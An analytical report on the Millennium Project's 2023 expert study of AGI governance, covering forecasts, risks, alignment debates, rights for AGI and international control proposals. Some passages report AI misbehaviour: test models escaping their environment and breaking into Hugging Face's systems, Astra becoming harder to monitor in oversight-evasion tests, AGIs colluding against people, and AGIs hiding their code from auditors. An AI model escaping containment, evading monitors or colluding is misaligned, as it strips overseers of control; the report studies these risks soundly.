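# The Millennium Project's 2023 expert study on governing artificial general intelligence (Phase 1)

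## How the study gathered its answers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could do almost any intellectual task about as well as a person, or better. In 2023 The Millennium Project, a futures research think tank in Washington, collected the views of 55 people on how AGI might come about and how the world might govern it. The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023) presents their answers and was Phase 1 of a longer study. Most of its 66 pages contain participants' own answers to 22 questions, grouped by question. Participants answered only the questions they had something to say about. They did not vote, and the project did not calculate percentages. A much larger questionnaire followed in the second phase.

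Jerome Glenn co-founded the Millennium Project, a think tank, in 1996 and still runs it. It specializes in foresight rather than AI research. It asks many people what they expect to happen and what they would do about it, with the help of local groups around the world that it calls Nodes. The Millennium Project (2026) reports that it has over 70 Nodes and that more than 4,500 experts have taken part in its work since it was founded.

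Glenn thought work on governing AGI should begin before AGI exists, because governance might otherwise not be ready in time. In *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a paper for the European Commission, Glenn (2023) argued that a treaty on AGI and the institutions to run it might take ten or twenty years, or more, while some experts expected AGI itself within ten to twenty. The study's web page, The Millennium Project's *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2023), gives shorter estimates of about ten years to negotiate agreements, design a system and begin to apply it, and as little as ten years until AGI.

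Glenn cited collections of expert forecasts for when AGI would arrive, but he cited nothing for his estimate that a treaty would take ten years. He also used that estimate to answer people who worried that early rules would stifle the technology, since rules that slow could not arrive in time to block the early work. That answers the worry, but the same delay is a problem for his own case, because the rules may also arrive too late to shape AGI.

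### Three definitions and 22 questions

The project sorted AI into three kinds. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) has limited purposes, and the project classed all AI in 2023 as ANI, including chatbots. A few months earlier, Glenn had placed ChatGPT in a "gray area" between narrow and general. The report defines AGI as a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act on its own to solve new and complex problems, with strategies as good as a human's or better. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AGI that has become independent of people. It sets its own goals without human understanding or control, and keeps extending its intelligence and reach beyond those of humanity as a whole.

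That last definition includes independence, so a machine far more intelligent than all of humanity that still obeyed people would not count as ASI. The contributors did not keep to this definition. Ben Goertzel, who heads SingularityNET, a network for sharing AI services among many developers, used "ASI" to mean superhuman ability. An anonymous retiree from the OECD, the economic organisation of mostly rich countries, discussed whether anyone could build an "aligned and controllable" ASI, which is a contradiction under the project's definition. Others doubted that AGI had a clear meaning. Two people answering the same question may therefore be talking about different kinds of machine.

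Glenn's main idea follows from the definitions. If ASI grows out of AGI and then escapes human control, people can influence it only beforehand, through what he calls the initial conditions of AGI. He suggests many such conditions, including continuous auditing and an off-switch that the system cannot disable.

A steering committee at the project wrote the 22 questions after reviewing articles, conference proceedings and online material. At least nine of the thirteen questions about AGI in Glenn's earlier paper for the Commission reappear in the study, some word for word. The first group, on origin, covers the path to AGI, the consequences of governing it badly and the initial conditions. The second covers values and alignment, meaning how to get an AI system to pursue what people intend. The next eight questions, on governance, range from international cooperation to legal rights for AGIs,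 and the seven after that, on control, deal with enforcement, crime, audits and the risk of war. The last question is an open one about what else needs attention.

Several of these questions presuppose part of their answer. Question 7 presupposes an "arms race" between nations and companies, and Question 17 that audits of AGI must be continuous. Question 15 is about what powers would make a UN convention on AGI effective, with no obvious room to say whether there should be one, though some people objected anyway. In the appendix of interview questions, Question 15 refers to "an international AGI treaty", but in the body of the report the answers appear under a heading about a "UN Convention on AGI", the instrument Glenn himself wanted.

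### Interviewed, written or quoted

The project listed 55 "experts and thought leaders" and invited them to answer whichever questions they liked. It noted in the questionnaire that each question could fill a book, asked for short answers and allowed a link for further detail. Some people gave interviews and others wrote their answers. For the rest, the project's staff searched videos, blog posts, papers and social media for passages that seemed relevant to a question and filed them under that question.

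That last route supplied more than half of the names. In slides for a planning meeting in Dubai in November 2023, The Millennium Project (2023) reported about 25 people interviewed and another 30 "documented". The slides have no separate figure for written replies, which presumably fall within the 25. The press release at publication, *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* (The Millennium Project, 2023), described the material as "interviews and collected insights from 55 AI experts", which is vague but fair. By August 2026, The Millennium Project's release for a new edition had changed this to "interviews with 55 leading AI thinkers", which is wrong by the project's own figures.

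The report does not systematically mark who was interviewed. A few entries show that the material came from other sources. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is listed as "via YouTube and OpenAI Blog". The entry for Erik Horvitz of Microsoft comes from a paper on GPT-4 that he co-wrote, and one from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute comes from Twitter. For others, including Bill Gates, it is unclear whether they were interviewed.

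Whether a person was interviewed or documented matters little for the ideas themselves. But a documented person never saw the question, so the answer can fit it poorly. Elon Musk's entry under Question 16, on organised crime and terrorism, is a general plea for a regulator and mentions neither. Missing answers are also harder to interpret. An interviewed person with no entry on enforcement probably chose to skip the question, whereas the staff may have found no suitable clip for a documented person. The text is also not always a direct quotation. Parts of the entry for Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, read like somebody's notes on a talk.

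### Who answered what

The 55 contributors include heads and founders of AI laboratories (Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI) and well-known academics such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The list also includes people who have long warned about AI, like Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, as well as two UN officials, a consultant to the US Department of Defense, a doctoral student and the science fiction author Karl Schroeder. Six contributors are from China, three of them anonymous, and two are from Russia, both anonymous. The project described its contributors as coming from the US, China, the UK, Canada, the EU and Russia, omitting two from Israel. No institution on the list is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

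The project did not publish a count of answers. The table below counts each person once per question and leaves out ChatGPT's two entries.

| Group | Question | Contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 1. Path from today's AI to AGI | 31 |
| | 2. Outcomes of bad or absent governance | 29 |
| | 3. Initial conditions and guardrails | 20 |
| Values | 4. Values to add for AGI | 13 |
| | 5. Top priorities among values | 7 |
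| | 6. How to achieve alignment | 18 |
| Governance | 7. Cooperation during an "arms race" | 15 |
| | 8. Options for governance | 15 |
| | 9. Risks of trying to govern | 6 |
| | 10. Rights for AGIs | 11 |
| | 11. Keeping governance flexible | 8 |
| | 12. Trials and experiments | 7 |
| | 13. Preventing centralised power | 5 |
| | 14. Where the best current work is | 4 |
| Control | 15. Enforcement powers | 7 |
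| | 16. Organised crime and terrorism | 10 |
| | 17. Values in continuous audits | 5 |
| | 18. Disruptions to enforcement | 5 |
| | 19. Correcting unforeseen actions | 7 |
| | 20. Effect of quantum computing | 6 |
| | 21. Preventing escalation and war | 12 |
| Closing | 22. Anything else | 7 |

In total, there are 248 answers, 80 of them to the first three questions. Only 18 of the 55 people have an entry under any of the seven questions on control. This is a serious weakness in a study of governance, because the material is most detailed on what AGI might be like and has little on how anyone would enforce rules about it.

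The best-known people appear mostly under the early questions. Altman appears under Questions 1 and 6, Hassabis under 1 and 2, Gates under 2 only and Sutskever under 1 only. The 2023 press release advertised Altman, Gates and Musk, who together account for six answers. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, is number 39 on the list but has no entry under any question, so the report contains the views of 54 people.

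Four much less famous contributors supplied 30% of all the answers, and 43 of the 100 given to Questions 9 to 22. Goertzel answered 21 questions, all but the seventh. The OECD retiree answered 19, and David Kelley of AGI Lab and Javier Del Ser of the Spanish research centre Tecnalia (the report calls him Juan) answered 17 each. The median contributor answered three.

The answers also vary in substance. The OECD retiree answered Question 7 with a ten-point programme, while Kelley answered Question 12 only with "SSIVA theory", the name of an ethical theory he favours, and gave the same one-sentence reply to Questions 6 and 11. The study's expert views on enforcement come from seven people: Goertzel, Del Ser, the OECD retiree, Schroeder, a UN official, a researcher at Alibaba and an anonymous member of a Chinese institute of international relations. They may well be right, but none of them works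 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or another leading Western laboratory.

Two entries from early 2023, under Questions 19 and 21, are ChatGPT's. The one under Question 19 proposes a "pause command" for tracing how an AGI reached a bad decision, so that a human can help to patch it, with a warning that such patches could build up and cause new anomalies. Glenn's paper of February 2023 contains the same proposal and warning in nearly the same words. Presumably somebody at the project had put Glenn's text into the prompt, so at least this entry is better read as Glenn's view than as a further opinion.

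### Funding and overlaps

The study began in December 2022 with two small sums, according to The Millennium Project's *First steps for Artificial General Intelligence governance study have begun* (2022). One was an unsolicited grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The other came from the contract for Glenn's paper for the European Commission. The Future of Life Institute and the Dubai Future Foundation later paid for Phase 1.

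Two contributors, Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, belong to the Future of Life Institute, and both used their answers to argue for the pause in AI development that they were then campaigning for. Paul Werbos, a retired programme director at the US National Science Foundation, sits on the project's AGI team and is also one of the 55 contributors, with five answers. Most of his answers promote what he calls quantum AGI, though he has no entry under the question on quantum computing. Another member of the team, Amara Angelica, was senior editor of Mindplex, a SingularityNET publication, and Goertzel of SingularityNET appears in the report more often than any other contributor.

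The Millennium Project disclosed these connections by printing the affiliations and thanking its funders, but it did not discuss them. Tegmark and Tallinn gave five of the 248 answers, too few to skew the full set. The SingularityNET connection matters more because Goertzel gave so many answers, but it did little to help Glenn's case for a UN convention, since Goertzel has little faith in governments or treaties. The more obvious problem is that the project handpicked its contributors, partly from its own circle, and did not report how it chose them or how many declined.

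### A survey with rates of agreement

In the same spring, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group in Oxford, used a very different method to survey a group of almost the same size about AGI. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports that 51 of the 92 experts invited responded, about half of them from AI laboratories. They rated up to 50 fixed statements about what the companies building AGI should do, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and took a median of eleven minutes.

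This design makes it possible to measure agreement among the survey's respondents and rank the proposals by support. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement, and 98% agreed that laboratories should test their models for dangerous capabilities and commission outside audits before releasing powerful ones. Support was weakest for the proposal that a laboratory should notify its rivals before releasing a powerful model. The Phase 1 answers can't be counted this way. If three of the five people under a question favour something, we can't infer that 60% of a wider group does, because each contributor chose which questions to answer, or the staff chose which answers to quote.

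GovAI's survey measured how far experts agreed, but Schuett and colleagues conceded that they did not know why people had agreed or disagreed. They suspected that the abstract wording had pushed agreement up. It is easier to support an "audit" when nobody has specified who does it and what happens after a failure. Their sample also leaned towards experts whom the team already knew, which is a familiar weakness. The Phase 1 format let people reject a question or propose something that a questionnaire writer would probably not have thought of, such as Schroeder's compulsory chip that would add fixed goals to every AI system. This format is a decent way to find out which positions exist and how their holders defend them.

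The two studies' results cannot be used to check each other, because GovAI asked about the conduct of companies and The Millennium Project asked mostly about states and treaties. At least one person, Stuart Russell, took part in both. *New Survey*, a summary by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues on GovAI's website, lists him among the 33 respondents it names. Which of the survey's 2,285 ratings are his is not disclosed, but the Phase 1 report includes nine answers under his name, with his arguments.

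## What contributors said about timelines, risks and alignment

### When AGI might arrive

About a third of the 31 people who answered The Millennium Project's first question discussed when AGI might arrive, and only five of them gave a figure.

| Contributor | Forecast in 2023 | In calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| Bart Selman, Cornell University | Possible by 2025 | 2025 |
| OECD retiree | As soon as one to five years | 2024–2028 |
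| Demis Hassabis | A few years, maybe within a decade | By about 2033 |
| Ben Goertzel | Perhaps just a few years | No date |
| Yoshua Bengio | "Significant probability" of superhuman AI in a few years | No date |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 20 years or less, possibly five | 2028–2043 |
| Stuart Russell | At least a decade for the ideas, perhaps another to make them work | About 2043, possibly much later |
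| Daphne Koller, Stanford University | Still far away | No date |
| Javier Del Ser | Far from AGI "in strict sense" | No date |

Hinton had long expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, but he had recently changed his mind. He compared forecasting to looking into fog, where a wall blocks the view about five years ahead. The rows in the table cover more than one event. Bengio was talking about superhuman AI, and Del Ser thinks AGI needs self-awareness.

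That autumn, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked a much larger group of AI researchers about the same thing in fixed wording. Their combined forecast, published in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A year earlier, the corresponding date had been 2060. Russell's estimate was close to 2047, while Selman, Hassabis and the OECD retiree gave much earlier dates.

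Such dates depend on how the question is asked, though. When Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation instead of every task, the answer moved to 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Respondents who had to name a year for each probability gave the every-task machine even odds of arriving within 17 years, while those who had to name a probability for each year gave it even odds within 34 years. The Phase 1 contributors had no common wording, so a ten-year gap between two of their dates may mean very little.

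### Routes to AGI

The contributors' dates rested on different ideas of what AI still lacked. Gabriel Mukobi, a doctoral student at Stanford, thought it lacked very little and expected successive versions of GPT to carry out longer tasks and recover better from failure. Ilya Sutskever argued for the same route. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and he reasoned that the best predictions require a grasp of the relations behind the words. Training models to predict text might therefore be enough to surpass human intelligence, perhaps with some small addition such as letting copies of a model practise against each other. The OECD retiree also expected scale to be enough, but worried that clever algorithms might make it unnecessary, in which case governments would have to watch many developers instead of a few large companies.

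Others wanted to combine methods. Goertzel proposed joining a language model to a logic engine and a program that evolves new ideas by variation and selection, all sharing one store of knowledge. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington listed five traditions of machine learning (logic, neural networks, evolution, statistics and analogy) and argued that each solves a problem the others do not. He doubted that even a perfect combination of the five would reach human-level intelligence unless some form of self-organisation emerged.

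Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, advised developers to abandon generative models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. He proposed instead a system that learns a model of the world by observing it. The system would predict an abstract summary of what will happen next, rather than every word or pixel, and use those predictions to plan over short and long periods. Judea Pearl of UCLA argued that an AGI needs a model of causes, because it must be able to work out what would have happened if one thing had been different and everything else the same. A system cannot work this out from correlations in data alone, whereas babies learn to do it by playing with things.

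Scaling has taken developers furthest so far. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI trained the model, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 graphics processors in its largest training run to date. Mukobi's short answer has held up better than most of the longer ones. LeCun may still be right about robots and the physical world, but developers did not need to follow his advice to get this far.

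### Has it arrived?

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and one of the 55 contributors, ended the press briefing on Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." He was more direct in Thompson's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), recorded before the launch, where he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." But when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this remark as proof that AGI had become a marketing term.

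AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. It notes that neither Brockman nor Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who had announced that "AGI has arrived", named a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. Some of the best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, where a system must work out the goal and how things work. In September Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

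Russell's 2023 answer is useful for judging Astra because it listed four abilities that AI still lacked. The first was a real understanding of language and the world. ARC-AGI-3 tests a small version of this, and Astra clearly builds usable models of unfamiliar worlds, at least when those worlds are simple games. The second was the integration of learning with knowledge. Astra scored far higher when the software kept its reasoning for it, but that is still some way from adding what it learns to a lasting store of knowledge.

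Long-range thinking at several levels of abstraction came third. Russell's example was AlphaGo, which plays Go by looking 50 or 60 moves ahead. For a robot that sends its motors a command every millisecond, looking 50 steps ahead would cover only 50 milliseconds. People avoid this problem by planning the journey first and the footsteps later. Astra can do this kind of planning on a computer, where it can build a 3D game or lay out a circuit board, but the published results include nothing comparable for a robot.

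Russell's fourth item was the cumulative discovery of concepts and theories, and he now looks too cautious about it. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proposed proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and check it. The researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 had expected AI to need 27 years to solve a problem of that class, but OpenAI had a candidate proof after three. The AGI Society points out that this is evidence about OpenAI's systems together, not about Astra alone.

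Whether AGI has arrived depends heavily on the definition. OpenAI's charter, quoted by Franzen (2026) in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." It is hard to claim that Astra meets this definition, given OpenAI's own results, such as 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. The Millennium Project's definition is easier to meet in one respect, since it accepts strategies similar to a human's, but it also requires a system that can edit its own code. OpenAI did give other models a significant role in supervising Astra's training, for the first time, but that is one system helping to train another rather than editing its own code. Gary Marcus, another Phase 1 contributor, answered Huang with a list of ten very different tasks that he and Miles Brundage had drawn up earlier. A system that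 could do eight of them would provide strong evidence of generality.

Astra comes close to meeting the project's definition of AGI, and anyone willing to drop the condition about self-editing could fairly say that AGI is here. AGI has not arrived under the definition in the researchers' survey, which includes wiring a house. Under the looser definition, Selman's prediction was a year too early, the OECD retiree and Hassabis predicted well, and Russell's prediction was far too late. Lambert Hogenhout of the UN Secretariat may have made the best prediction. He expected no single moment of arrival, because people would adjust their definition of AGI at every step.

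### Four kinds of danger

Contributors had quite different fears. Russell, Max Tegmark and Eliezer Yudkowsky feared that people would lose control. Russell argued that systems more capable than humans of acting in the world are more powerful than humans, so people will not keep the power to decide unless somebody designs those systems correctly. On timing, Tegmark said that by the time modern humans were clearly smarter than Neanderthals, it was too late for the Neanderthals to do anything about it.

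Yudkowsky listed 17 ways in which AGI is worse than nuclear weapons, including that bombs do not copy or improve themselves and that physicists can calculate their force beforehand. He also argued that AGIs might side with each other against people. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Two programs that can read each other's code can avoid mutual betrayal, because each can cooperate on condition that it can prove the other will. People have no code to show, so the AGIs could exclude them from the agreement. This argument works best for programs with readable code, and neural networks are largely opaque even to the people who train them.

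Bill Gates worried about misuse, such as cyberattacks by "bad guys" with better AI than everyone else's. Erwu Liu of Tongji University in Shanghai worried about concentration of power, which could tempt its holders to use AGI for political or military gain. Domingos thought the biggest and most neglected danger was incompetent AI. He said AI systems already made consequential decisions badly because they were not intelligent enough, and that making them smarter would make them safe.

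Events have supported Gates's view more than Domingos's. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Less intelligent models could not have done this. Better AI does fix the mistakes Domingos had in mind, but it makes the other three dangers worse.

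In 2023 Hinton thought it foolish to be either optimistic or pessimistic. Some contributors have since estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hinton has put it at 10% to 20%, and that Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%.

### "50% of AI researchers"

In the Phase 1 report, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry, said that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance that humans go extinct because they cannot control AI. He asked who would board a plane if half of its engineers gave it those odds of crashing.

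The figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 4,271 authors from two leading machine learning conferences and received 738 responses, some of them partial. One question was how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, so at least half of those who answered it gave 10% or more.

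Harris therefore had the arithmetic right, but he left out disempowerment and the sample size. AI Impacts put this question to only a random subset of the 738 and did not report how many people answered. In its very similar 2023 survey, most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. At the same shares, the 2022 question would have gone to about 40 to 370 people. Another subset, asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI for any reason, gave a median of only 5%. These answers are inconsistent, because the broader risk cannot be smaller than the narrower one, and they show how rough the numbers are.

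Even so, other survey questions produced similar results. A more general question in 2022 asked about "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction as the example. 48% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance, while a quarter gave them zero. In 2023, between 37.8% and 51.4% of 2,778 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. Harris could more safely have said "between four and five in ten".

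Critics have questioned who answers such surveys. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, who had ignored her own invitation, guessed that busy senior people would do the same, leaving juniors to respond. Another worry is that alarmed researchers are keener to take part. AI Impacts checked this by looking only at respondents who had hardly thought about the subject, and their median was also 5%. That answers the worry about bias well, but it does not show that the respondents are good forecasters. AI researchers have nothing for extinction like the decades of crash records that aircraft engineers can use, so the comparison with the plane is too strong.

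### Can anyone align it?

Contributors who ranked values for AGI gave very different answers. Goertzel put compassion first, the OECD retiree put avoiding extinction first, and David Kelley wanted freedom and no government regulation. A contributor from the Russian Academy of Science preferred features that can be checked, namely a "red button" and decisions that the system can at least partly explain. Russell pointed out that an existing OECD principle requires AI to "function appropriately" without defining the phrase. The bigger dispute was over how to make a machine act on any values.

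Yudkowsky said that nobody knows how to align AGI. He had given up after trying for ten years, and he thought everyone should stop developing it. Sam Altman called it "almost impossible" to keep AI aligned as it becomes superintelligent, but he thought developers should release weaker systems and learn from their failures, so that they would not have to get alignment right in one shot. Hinton similarly expected control to come from many small experiments rather than philosophers' speculation. The two sides differ over whether the failures of weak systems teach people enough about strong ones. If a superintelligent system behaves in ways its predecessors did not, developers may still have to get it right the first time.

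Russell argued that perfect alignment is neither feasible nor necessary, provided that the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences and that it remains unsure what those are. Suppose it estimates that a plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to people. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If it asks first, and people veto the plan in the bad case, the average rises to 5. By the same logic, it should let people switch it off, since their wish to do so suggests that it is doing harm. The gain disappears if the machine becomes certain, or if people are worse than it is at judging the plan. Russell expects the uncertainty to last, because little in today's world reveals what people would want in a very different one. His design also requires a machine that really has the aim of satisfying human preferences. Yudkowsky thinks the entire difficulty is getting a superintelligence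 to care what people want, since it will know exactly what that is.

Connor Leahy, who runs the alignment company Conjecture, considered full alignment absurdly hard. He aimed for the more limited goal of a system whose makers know before running it what it cannot or will not do. Russell had a similar fallback. If proving general systems safe turns out to be too difficult, he would allow only forms of AI that can be proven safe, such as programs that answer yes or no by sound logical steps.

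LeCun found alignment much less mysterious. He said developers could make a system satisfy an objective by building it to optimise that objective, and could then choose objectives that match human values. He argued that societies already do this for powerful entities through corporate law. Yudkowsky replied that corporations consist of people, whereas AGIs would be less friendly to humans, faster than any regulator, better at coordinating with each other, and smarter in a way that makes the comparison useless.

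His reply handles the law well but doesn't address LeCun's first step, which is also open to doubt, for reasons Ray Kurzweil explains in his entry. "Outer misalignment" means the objective people give a system differs from what they intend. "Inner misalignment" means the methods a system learns for reaching its goal produce bad behaviour anyway. Better laws might help with outer misalignment but would do nothing about inner misalignment.

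Goertzel thought the technical problem of alignment was more or less solved, because ChatGPT almost always gives the right answer when asked what a kind and thoughtful person would do. He was worried instead about governments and companies, which build most AI and care first about their own dominance. He is surely right that people with bad aims can use an aligned system. But correct answers about ethics prove only that a model can identify what people value, which Yudkowsky never doubted.

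OpenAI's own tests of Astra are awkward for Altman's plan in particular, because developers can only learn from failures they can see. Fried reports that the company found Astra harder to monitor than earlier models in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight. The model still seems to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks, but OpenAI called the decline in monitorability serious. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, said publicly in September that his company still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios.

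### Rights for AGI

Contributors disagreed about whether AGIs should have rights, mainly over what would earn them. Liu thought consciousness would make rights a moral duty. The OECD retiree agreed about sentient minds but didn't want anyone to spend time on the question while extinction was a threat. Goertzel thought it depended on whether an AI could freely enter the social contract. He noted that AIs can copy themselves, so if each had one vote, they would immediately be the majority, and he suggested separate votes on human and AI matters. Domingos found the idea ridiculous because even a Tamagotchi, an electronic toy pet, can act as if it suffers. Del Ser wanted AGIs to be property, with owners responsible for the AGIs' actions. Russell would grant no rights until scientists can tell with confidence whether machines are sentient, and he advised against giving machines humanlike features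 in the meantime because these would mislead people's judgement. His caution seems the most sensible position, though it doesn't address what to do if machines ask for rights first, as the podcaster Lex Fridman expected them to.

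## What contributors said about international control

The report's appendix lists seven possible models for governing AGI, which Glenn drew up for his European Commission paper. He named a weakness in each.

| Model | Weakness |
|---|---|
| A body with enforcement powers, like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or the World Trade Organization (WTO) | Probably too static for AGI |
| A scientific panel like the one on climate change, alongside treaties | Has not produced a governance system for the climate |
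| A live online system showing which AGIs have an audit and a licence | No proof that information alone can govern AGI |
| Coordinating committees that rely on national sanctions, court rulings and insurance premiums | Too many ways for developers to avoid the standards |
| Audits and licences based on standards from the UN or the standards bodies ISO and IEEE | Every country would have to ratify an agreement |
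| Splitting the work among existing bodies for telecoms, trade and intellectual property | Would not cover every AGI |
| A "Decentralized Semi-Autonomous TransInstitution" | Hardest to set up, because the concepts are new |

Glenn thought the last model, the "TransInstitution", could be the most effective, but no contributor mentioned it. The term is his word for a body that governments, businesses, universities and other groups run together.

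The climate model is the closest to something that exists today. The UN now has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is meant to give all countries the same evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The OECD retiree had asked for a shared evidence base in 2023, as the first of ten steps towards an agreement. Glenn's doubt about the model still applies, since governments can accept the same evidence without agreeing on any rules.

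### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Contributors were much more interested in the IAEA, which promotes civilian nuclear power and sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting material to bombs. Gary Marcus, Stuart Russell and Yudong Yang of the Alibaba Research Institute all wanted something like it, though they had different roles in mind. Marcus feared that 193 countries would each make their own rules and require companies to train separate models. The agency he proposed would also do research and build tools against cybercrime and disinformation. Yang wanted the UN General Assembly to give an agency authority over military uses of AGI. Russell called such a body "a start".

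Lambert Hogenhout of the UN Secretariat liked the idea too, but he expected it to be much harder than setting up the IAEA. Atomic bombs already existed when governments founded the IAEA, whereas nobody in 2023 knew what AI would be able to do in five or ten years. AI also has many uses with grey areas between them, unlike nuclear technology, which divides fairly clearly into energy and bombs. He thought military use was not the only danger of AGI, or even the main one, so an AGI agency would have to deal with risks that nobody has yet defined. He added that bombs require rare materials, but researchers publish their AI methods and many people can get the hardware, so somebody could build a dangerous system "more or less unnoticeably".

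His point about hardware has held up least well, because training a model like Astra takes so many graphics processors that they are hard to hide. The grey areas are a bigger problem. Inspectors who find a data centre don't have a good idea of what it is for, as they would if they found a store of highly enriched uranium.

Irakli Beridze, who runs a UN centre on AI and crime, advised governments to study the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, because these also cover technology with peaceful uses, though he thought none of them could be copied. The chemical industry took part in negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, and he wanted AI companies to be included in the same way. Yoshua Bengio was encouraged that rivals signed nuclear treaties in the middle of the Cold War, when each side thought it might lose more by staying out. Those treaties are a good answer to people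 who say that rivals never agree, but the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos from satellites, and AI has no obvious equivalent.

The OECD retiree thought no existing model was good enough, because the world has coped with some cheating on nuclear weapons, drugs and emissions, but a single unaligned ASI could cause extinction. Even the safety records of airlines, nuclear power plants and the most secure biological laboratories would be inadequate. If the retiree is right about the danger, an agency as good as the IAEA would not be enough, since North Korea built a bomb despite the IAEA.

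The comparison with nuclear weapons remains popular. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, point to nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that the world has governed before. In September 2026, a candidate for UN secretary-general called for regulating AI much like nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). But in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy calls an IAEA for AI unlikely because verification is practically impossible. He says that governments may keep their most advanced work secret, that the technology has a huge number of users, and that developers can build it into many kinds of system.

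### What inspectors could check

Several contributors discussed verification. Beridze wanted a new international organisation to certify the auditing firms and software that would check AGI systems. He repeatedly called trust the key, but did not explain what would create it between rival governments. Ben Goertzel said that continuously auditing an AGI was not an especially hard technical problem, and that his company TrueAGI was working on it. The contributor from the Russian Academy of Science expected auditors to rely on existing tests for bias, inaccuracy and shifts in a model's outputs.

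Those tests work on a system that isn't hiding anything. In his earlier paper, Glenn asked whether anyone could inspect an AGI that hid its constantly rewritten code, or stop it from learning how auditors evaluate it. None of the five people who answered the question on audits addressed this. Glenn's questions matter more now that OpenAI has found Astra harder to monitor than earlier models.

Gabriel Mukobi suggested tracking the physical parts of AI, including graphics processors and the lithography machines that print chips. Of the contributors' proposals, this is the closest to the IAEA's accounting for uranium. He did not say who would keep the register. Inspectors could use it to locate chips and find undeclared data centres, but they would need another method to find out what the chips are computing.

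Russell's proposal deals with that gap. He thought governments would eventually have to regulate computer hardware so that it runs only code that is certifiably safe. Phones already do something similar when they block apps without an approved signature. But a signature shows only that somebody approved the code, and nobody can yet prove that a large neural network is safe. Older chips would also keep working without the check, and whoever issued the certificates would gain great power over computing. Karl Schroeder also wanted to regulate hardware, because he saw no credible way to control AI through software. He would require a special chip only in participating countries, so developers could build AI without it elsewhere.

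Jaan Tallinn favoured a ceiling on compute, a maximum number of operations that a developer may use on a "black box" AI. He accepted that this was cruder than rules about what a system can do, but he thought it would be easier to enforce. An auditor could estimate the total from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. The weakness is that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. If they halved it every year, the ceiling would have to fall to about 3% of its original level within five years to keep that ability out of reach.

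The EU's AI Act has since set a compute threshold. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as a potential "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents, but the threshold does not limit how much compute it may use. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

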